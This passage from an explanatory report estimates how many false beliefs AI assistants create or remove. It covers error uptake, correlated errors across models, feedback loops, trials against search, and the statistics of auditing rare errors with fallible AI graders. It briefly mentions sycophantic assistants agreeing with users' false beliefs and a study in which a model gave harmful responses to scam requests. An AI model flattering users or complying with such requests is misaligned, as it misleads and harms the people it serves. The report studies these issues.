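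Corrections also lose some of their effect over time. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrected false headlines and tested belief in them immediately and then after a week or a month. Belief in the corrected headlines partly returned but stayed below belief in uncorrected ones. Corrections lasted best when they repeated the false detail and then gave the true one. Belief in the uncorrected headlines did not fade over either period, although repeating the headlines in the tests may have sustained it.

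The assistant that made an error may be well placed to correct it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), a chatbot told 120 people a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page then corrected it. All three corrections reduced belief in the myth, with no detectable difference between them, but people trusted the chatbot more if it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other groups). The experiment had no group that never heard the myth, so it can't show whether belief returned to its original level. In ordinary use, the larger problem is that a user who has closed the conversation will often receive no correction.

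### One user over a year

Suppose a person gets five factual answers a day from an assistant and 1% of them are false. That is about 18 false answers a year (5 × 365 × 0.01). With an uptake of 0.4, the assistant causes the person to form about seven false beliefs a year.

Several of these assumed values may be too high. ChatGPT's weekly users averaged about 3.6 messages a day in mid-2025, and many of those messages weren't requests for facts. People leave some answers unread, and two answers with the same mistake give a person only one false belief. The uptake of 0.4 is also above the compromise figure of 0.3 suggested earlier.

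Other assumptions may be too low. OpenAI found a major false claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers to typical questions, and one answer can contain several. The calculation also leaves out people who hear the falsehood from the user, and the average doesn't show whether errors are concentrated among vulnerable users. The table shows how much the result changes under other plausible values.

| | Low | Central | High |
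|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers a day | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Uptake (u) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False answers a year | 7 | 18 | 88 |
| New false beliefs a year | 1.5 | 7 | 35 |

How many of these beliefs a person holds at one time depends on how long they last:

False beliefs held = new false beliefs per year × average duration in years

Someone who acquires seven false beliefs a year would hold about two at any time if they last three months. If they last five years, the number would eventually level off at about 36. No experiment has measured how long false beliefs from an assistant's ordinary errors last, although this affects the number held as much as the error rate does.

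A much lower error rate would make the problem hard for any one person to notice. At one false answer in 10,000, the same user would receive one roughly every five and a half years. A billion such users would still form 73 million false beliefs a year.

### When many people receive the same error

These yearly totals are averages, and they don't show whether a million people each believe a different falsehood or all believe the same one. Suppose that N users ask an assistant the same question, and each has a probability p of getting a false answer. Let r be the correlation between users' errors, which is 0 if each error is independent and 1 if everyone gets a false answer whenever anyone does. Each user's result has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of users has a covariance of r times that. Adding these up and dividing by N² gives:

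Variance of the share misled = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

"Misled" here means given a false answer, so the share of users who believe that answer also depends on u. As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but r does not. The table uses a million users and an error rate of 1%.

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the share misled | If one user gets a false answer, chance that another does |
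|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percentage points | 1% |
| 0.02 | 1.4 points | 3% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 points | 11% |
| 1 | 9.9 points | 100% |

The average share misled is 1% in every row. With independent errors, almost exactly 10,000 users get a false answer on each question. With a correlation of 0.1, the number varies greatly between questions, and the standard deviation alone isn't enough to determine the pattern. The assistant might mislead 11% of users on one question in eleven and nobody on the rest. Or it might mislead everyone on one question in a thousand and 0.9% of users on the others. Both patterns have a correlation of about 0.1, but only the second can mislead the whole population on the same question.

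Correlation between errors doesn't change the expected total harm if each false belief does the same harm however many people share it. It raises the total when harm grows faster than the number of people misled, as it might with a false voting deadline or a rumor that a bank is failing. If harm rose with the square of the share misled, a correlation of 0.1 would multiply the expected harm by about 11. Comparing answers with a friend also catches fewer errors when the errors are correlated. But journalists are more likely to notice one shared error than a million unrelated ones, and one fix can remove it for everyone who asks afterward.

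### Repeated errors from one model

The correlation between users' false beliefs depends largely on whether a model gives them the same wrong answer or a new guess each time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats. On Med-HALT, a medical test, models changed their answers to more than half the questions when the format changed, though their accuracy hardly moved. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the errors were mostly consistent. In one medical example, a model repeatedly chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient, despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy, while a related model's choice varied with the order of the options. Both errors would count equally in an ordinary accuracy test, but the consistent one would mislead far more people in the same way.

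The models in that study were mostly small and old. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gives figures for more recent ones. Each question came with two different sets of documents. If a model erred on the first set, it was between 3.0 times (Mistral) and 10.7 times (Gemini) as likely to err on the second as when it had got the first right. GPT-5.5's ratio was 6.8. For a ratio R, the formula's correlation is:

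r = p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]

If these ratios held for an assistant that errs 1% of the time, r would be between 0.02 and 0.09, and the share misled would have a standard deviation of 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The result suggests that a correlation near 0.1 is plausible, although mortgage files are very different from everyday questions.

Making models more consistent could raise the correlation further. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar benchmark performance, those that applied concepts more consistently were more likely to repeat a serious medical mistake when the case was reworded.

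### Errors shared by different models

Using several companies' models would reduce the correlation only if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

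| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern, since accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more likely than others to mislead both people and models. The 60% can't serve as r because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens.

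*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Spiro asked each model for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

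That description is too strong, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of all events happened and two models made unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.80. All three models overestimated the likelihood of events, by an average of 7 to 14 points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

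Shared errors also deprive a society of information that independent judgments would provide. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is a philosophical assessment of using one algorithm for all decisions in fields such as hiring and lending. It finds this loss of information a more compelling objection than the worry that the same people would be rejected everywhere.

### Feedback between AI output and public belief

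Shumailov and colleagues showed that when developers indiscriminately train new models on text that older models wrote, rare material disappears, a process called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates it with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 16% chance of missing a given number, so repeated rounds of rolling and reweighting soon eliminate some numbers.

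This sort of drift affects true and false claims alike. Under pure resampling, a claim that makes up 1% of the statements on a question has a 1% chance of eventually displacing all the others. The main danger is to facts that few people write about, which a common misconception could crowd out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse need not happen when developers add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing human text with it. *RAG Collapse* reports a similar narrowing when models retrieve documents they wrote themselves, which could happen through web search without any new training.

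Beliefs can also spread through people. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the training loop from a social one, in which people take up an assistant's statements and repeat them to others. People choose what to repeat, so they can filter out errors or favor the catchy ones.

Some researchers have modeled how such loops might develop. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) describes a mathematical model in which each generation of AI learns people's preferences from the previous generation's output, which could make the results steadily more alike. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarizes a simulation in which people can learn from an AI that tracks the population's average. The simulation builds on Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying may leave a population no better off because fewer people check whether what they copy is still true. The paper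 also summarizes a model in which people choose between making an effort and using AI, and their welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

These results follow from the models' assumptions and don't show what is happening now. A simpler calculation depends on k, the average number of further false answers that each false answer leads to through what people write and repeat. If k is below 1, the total is the original number multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − k), so feedback adds about 11% if k is 0.1 and doubles the total if k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. Researchers would need to measure k, and none of this work estimates it.

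Observations of real people are scarcer and harder to interpret. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that feedback between people and models will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs, and reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but a new release may also change who uses a model and what they use it for. Diversity can also fall because people converge on the truth.

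Spiro tested whether AI had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but after allowing for movement toward the true outcome, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The second set of forecasts was taken only about two months after the launch, when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models Spiro tested. The study also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions.

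## What people would have believed without the assistant

An assistant can create millions of false beliefs and still leave the public better informed, because its correct answers also replace mistakes that people would otherwise have made. Its net effect is a difference:

Net effect = false beliefs created − false beliefs prevented or removed

A positive result means that people hold more false beliefs than they would have held without the assistant. Calculating it takes two quantities that the harm formula leaves out. Let b be the share of people who would have held a false belief on the question without the assistant, and c the share of those people whom a correct answer puts right. Then:

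Net false beliefs per answer = p × u − (1 − p) × b × c

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people ask the assistant whether antibiotics cure flu and another 10,000 ask it for a tax deadline. It gives 2% of each group a wrong answer, and 40% of the people who get a wrong answer believe it. Correct answers leave half of the people who would otherwise have been mistaken with the right belief. Many people wrongly believe that antibiotics cure flu, but without the assistant, almost everyone who wanted the deadline would have found it on the tax authority's website.

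| | Antibiotics and flu | Tax deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been wrong without the assistant (b) | 20% | 1% |
| False beliefs created | 80 | 80 |
| False beliefs prevented or removed | 980 | 49 |
| Net effect | 900 fewer | 31 more |

With these values, the assistant improves public knowledge if more than about 1.6% of people would otherwise have been wrong.

Uptake (u) has to be measured against the same baseline as b. Most of the experiments behind the earlier estimates of u compared people who saw a false answer with people who had no help. If the people who saw the false answer would otherwise have searched the web, some would have found the same mistake there, and u would be lower.

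### The choice of comparison

An assistant can look helpful or harmful depending on what people would have used instead. *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* reports that students diagnosed 63.6% of cases correctly without Google and 76.2% with it. An assistant that brought them to 70% would be better than no help but worse than Google.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative American surveys, on crime rates and vaccine safety, to ChatGPT, Google or no help. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as people with Google.

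There is much less evidence about asking an acquaintance, and Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisers doesn't show how often an acquaintance would have been right.

### Political knowledge

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of the larger comparisons of chatbots with search, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an ordinary search engine, and rated the statements again.

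Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by nearly the same amount whether people used a chatbot or search. It widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search users. In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support users' existing views made no detectable difference.

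The institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". The trial is good evidence against a large harm on these topics, but it doesn't show that chatbots and search are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides. Chatbots could have been worse than search by as much as a third of the benefit of doing research, or better by as much as half of it.

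The trial was also limited because participants rated only statements that the researchers had prepared. If a chatbot invented a figure for the prison population and the user believed it, the trial would detect that new false belief only if it changed the user's rating of one of the 16 statements. The trial was therefore better at detecting when a chatbot removed a false belief than when it created one.

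### Medical self-assessment

Assistants did worse against the baseline in a medical trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

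When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which people did 43% of the time overall.

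The models' knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. People often left out important symptoms, and 16 of the 30 opening messages examined were incomplete. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were correct, and users were poor at choosing among them. An accuracy test without real users would have missed these problems. The estimate p × u would have missed them too, since much of the loss came from information that never reached the user, not from false statements that the user believed.

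The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated cases. Both recognized all five emergencies, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker underestimated one. Unlike the symptom checker, the AI systems sometimes recommended emergency care unnecessarily. Ten cases are very few, and no patients took part. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants' scores were higher and poorly predicted the real results.

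People relying on their own judgment also make many mistakes. A review cited in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* included studies in which laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time. The review found that laypeople, language models and symptom checkers were all moderately accurate on average.

### AI-assisted search

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of AI search in which 90 Americans judged which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used a tool built on GPT-3.5 and others used a conventional search engine. Four of the five comparisons were routine, but the researchers chose the fifth because the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down.

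| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on routine comparisons | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the comparison the model tended to get wrong | 47% | 93% |
| Average time per comparison | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The difference on routine comparisons was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates questions the model handles well from one it doesn't.

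Trials comparing learning from AI with learning from web search have had mixed results. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research debated topics such as school uniforms with either gpt-5-mini or a search engine. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could give afterward or in how well they reasoned. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, ran a longer experiment in which people learned about nutrition over eight days. Those assigned to ChatGPT scored lower on average in the final test than those who used Google with AI Overviews switched off, especially on questions that required critical evaluation. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches. Shallow knowledge may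 leave people less able to notice later mistakes, even if they don't yet believe anything false.

The material an assistant draws on could matter as much as the chat format. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums, and compared it with an ordinary digital guide. Voters who used the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This is encouraging because the digital guide was already a good source.

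Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with search that had no AI features, but many people who use Google now see an AI Overview first. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen tested these summaries in a field experiment. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that among 1,065 Chrome users, an overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% without improving people's experience of searching. If publishers produce less because they lose traffic, the information people can find without AI could become worse for everyone, and a trial that compares individuals at one moment would not detect that.

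Two other large experiments on AI answers in search measured different outcomes. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzed what 37,561 Washington Post readers read when some of them saw an AI answer above their search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages with and without summaries. Neither was designed to show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

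### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can remove false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also declined. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

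The 20% is the average drop in how strongly people believed the theory, not the share of believers who gave it up. Someone who started at 80 on the 100-point scale and moved by the average amount would end at 64, still leaning toward the theory. The two-month result comes from only one of the two experiments, the first, which had 748 participants.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, which cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still show the 20% reduction and the two-month effect.

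Replications give a stronger reason to trust the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A separate team found a similar effect for conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

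Members of the original team have extended the work:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human.
- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. The conversations reduced their confidence more than simply telling them that the claim was wrong, and the firmest believers changed most.
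- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to much older prejudices.

Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the method also works on theories that are still emerging.

These experiments show what an assistant can do when researchers recruit believers and instruct the model to change their minds. They don't measure c in ordinary use, where few people ask an assistant to challenge them and a sycophantic assistant may agree with them instead. The same methods can also increase belief in conspiracies, although Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase.

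### When different people gain and lose

One objection to subtracting gains from losses is that they may fall on different people. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a false answer gets no benefit from a stranger's better understanding of antibiotics.

The objection is weaker when errors are spread evenly, because the people who are harmed also benefit. Someone who asked 500 questions like the one about antibiotics would, on average, form 4 false beliefs and avoid or lose 49 others. The objection is stronger when an assistant serves some groups worse than others, or when some people stopped using a better source.

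Some evidence suggests that effects differ between groups. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, who judged images presented in a misleading context. A fact-checking chatbot slightly improved their judgments at first, by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage had gone, and the chatbot group had declined relative to the control group, most sharply in India and Singapore. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in the *Supplementary materials* to a study of news searches, say that chatbot-guided search can widen gender gaps in political knowledge. BallotBot, by contrast, made information seem easier to acquire for less-informed voters.

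Researchers can check for such differences by reporting results for each group as well as the average. But no trial can determine whether one group's gain justifies another's loss, which is an ethical question.

### Grave errors and trivial corrections

One grave error could do more harm than many trivial corrections prevent. Adding severity to both sides deals with this in principle. If g is the harm avoided for each false belief prevented or removed:

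Net harm per answer = p × u × s − (1 − p) × b × c × g

In the antibiotics example, the assistant removes about 12 false beliefs for each one it creates. It would still do net harm if the beliefs it created were, on average, more than 12 times as harmful as those it removed.

Correct answers can also prevent serious harm. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. An accurate estimate of the harm has to count both answers.

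The available evidence can't settle which side is larger. The control group in that trial was better at identifying the most serious conditions, but no better at choosing the right level of care. The trial also included only 1,800 cases in which people used a model, so a grave error that occurred once in 10,000 conversations would have had an 84% chance of not appearing.

### Topics where the assistant is worse

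A favorable average can hide topics on which people would do better without the assistant. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, people using the AI tool were 3 points more accurate than people using search on routine comparisons, but 46 points less accurate on the difficult one. If both figures are accurate, the tool would have the better average as long as fewer than about 6% of questions were like the difficult one. People who asked those questions would be right only half as often as people who used search. They would have little reason to switch, since users of the two tools rated their results as equally reliable.

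Calculating the net effect for each topic would expose the problem, and developers could then direct people to a better source where one exists. Warnings about particular answers can also help. In a second experiment with 120 people, coloring the numbers the model had low confidence in raised accuracy on a difficult comparison from 26% to between 53% and 58%.

Even on topics where the assistant reduces false beliefs overall, that benefit doesn't excuse errors a developer could easily fix. In the antibiotics example, a developer deciding whether to correct the 2% of answers that are false should compare the assistant with a corrected version, not with no assistant. The 980 false beliefs prevented or removed don't justify leaving the errors in place, because the corrected version would prevent or remove them too.

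## How many answers must be checked to measure a rare error

The medical trial described above was far too small to measure an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The number of answers to check depends on how rare the error is, how precise the estimate must be and how reliably the checker recognizes a mistake.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose that a share p of answers contain a serious error, and someone checks n answers chosen independently at random. Each answer has a 1 − p chance of being free of the error, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

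(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np = 3 and:

Upper limit on the error rate = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table assumes that a person takes five minutes to check an answer.

| Rate to rule out | Answers to check, with no errors found | Checking time |
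|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 250 million hours |

It would therefore take 125 people a year to show that an error rate is below one in a million, and they could not conclude this if they found even one error among the three million answers.

The limit also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If 1% of the questions concern medication, a test that finds no errors in 30,000 answers includes only about 300 on that subject. The test rules out an overall error rate above 1 in 10,000, but the error rate on medication questions could still be as high as 1 in 100.

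The 5% is the chance of a clean test if the true rate is at the limit. It is not the chance that the true rate is above the limit, which also depends on what was known before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude from a period without failures. There is only a 50% chance that an equally long period without failures will follow. Applied to answers, their formula gives the chance that the next m will be clean after n clean ones:

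Chance = n ÷ (n + m)

If three million checked answers contained no errors, the chance of no errors in the next 4.3 billion, roughly a day of ChatGPT messages, would be 0.07%.

### When a test finds some errors

If 10 of 10,000 checked answers contain an error, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true rate were 0.05%, a sample this size would contain 10 or more errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.18%, the sample would contain 10 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

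The precision of an estimate of a rare error rate depends on how many errors are found. With k errors, the margin of error is roughly 2 ÷ √k of the estimate, or about 20% for 100 errors and 6% for 1,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% therefore requires checking about a million answers. That is over thirty times as many as are needed to rule out a higher rate when no errors appear.

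Comparing two models also requires checking many answers. Suppose an old model makes 10 errors in 10,000 answers and a new one makes 5 in the same number. The new model's measured error rate is half the old one's, but a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time if the two models were equally reliable.

### Repeated and related questions

These calculations assume that each answer provides independent evidence. Asking the same question ten times provides less, because a model that gets it right once will probably get it right again. If a test has n answers in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, then:

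Effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If 10,000 questions are asked ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 answers provide about as much information as 18,000 independent ones. If none contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1 in 6,000, rather than the 1 in 33,000 that 100,000 independent answers would give. Taking several answers from one conversation also reduces the effective sample size.

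Repetition does help to measure the risk from a particular question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a scam email. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of them produced at least one harmful response. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. The study did not test ordinary factual questions, but anyone measuring an average error rate with a limited number of checks should likewise spread them across many different questions.

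Researchers who can't avoid checking related items can still calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the relationship. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares 65,704 pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers. Treating every pair as independent would have made the results look far too precise. Instead, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result from all the pairs in those papers. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied.

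### Mistakes by the grader

Checking millions of answers by hand is so expensive that developers use AI graders, which introduce errors of their own. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. (Papers on AI graders often swap the two terms because they treat a correct answer as the positive result.)

Suppose the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity marks a million answers.

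| | Answers with an error | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |

Although the grader grades 99.9% of all answers correctly, only 8% of the answers it flags contain a real error, and the share it flags is eleven times the true error rate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, can remove this bias. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of flags:

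Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 1 in 10,000. The correction works perfectly here because both properties of the grader are known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labeled, and a tiny mistake about specificity ruins the result:

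| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated errors per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −0.1 |
| 99.90% (the true value) | 1.0 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 |

A difference of 0.01 percentage points in specificity adds or removes about 100 false alarms per million answers, as many as there are real errors. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 1.0 to about 1.1 errors per 10,000 answers.

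Measuring a grader's specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 correct answers labeled by people. Even then, the grader's corrected estimate of the error rate could be off by about 100%. People checking that many answers would find around 38 real errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third without any grader.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for when a corrected grader is more precise than people working alone. It compares the two for the same number of human labels and assumes that the grader can mark unlimited answers. By this formula, a grader with 99% sensitivity and specificity helps only if the assistant's error rate is above about 1%. With 95% for both, the error rate has to be above about 6%. As a rule of thumb, a grader used this way must be wrong less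 often than the assistant it is grading.

Small calibration sets have made corrected rates unreliable in practice. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without the virus, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend items missing from a catalog, specificity on one dataset depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

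A grader calibrated on one assistant's answers may not be calibrated for another's, either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends checking this score before trusting a correction. This is sensible but not enough for rare errors, since the grader in the example above scores 0.899 and its corrected estimate is still fragile.

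### How well graders find factual errors

In published tests, AI graders fall well short of 99.9% specificity. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The raters judged 28% of the answers wrong, while the grader rejected 37.9%. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because they were true but not specific enough. If only 1% of the answers had been wrong, the same grader would have rejected about 16%, and 94% of the rejected answers would have been correct.

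Many researchers report only how often a grader agrees with people. In a check of 500 facts, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that their grader correctly judged 92% of facts in short answers and 94% in long ones. OpenAI reported 75% agreement for the grader it used to measure ChatGPT's error rates. For rare errors, such figures are nearly useless without separate values for sensitivity and specificity, because if 1 answer in 10,000 is wrong, a grader that approves everything is 99.99% accurate.

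An automatic check may also pass a conversation in which its grader has recorded a problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the final check ignored its scores and considered only crashes and a few fixed rules. No formula can correct for a check that never flags anything, because its results are the same whether the defect rate is 1% or 50%.

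Adding graders has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one grader made on HealthBench. Three other graders repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Human labels contain errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five hidden claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists judged disputes between the existing label and an AI checker's verdict, with evidence for each. People therefore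 seem better at settling a specific disagreement than at checking a difficult claim from scratch, although repeated exposure to the same claims may account for some of the improvement. Everyday facts should be easier to check than research claims, but an audit looking for one error in 10,000 answers can tolerate very few human mistakes.

### Checking some answers more often than others

Auditors can get much more from each human check by stratified sampling, which means dividing answers into groups and checking some groups more heavily. They then weight each group by its share of all answers:

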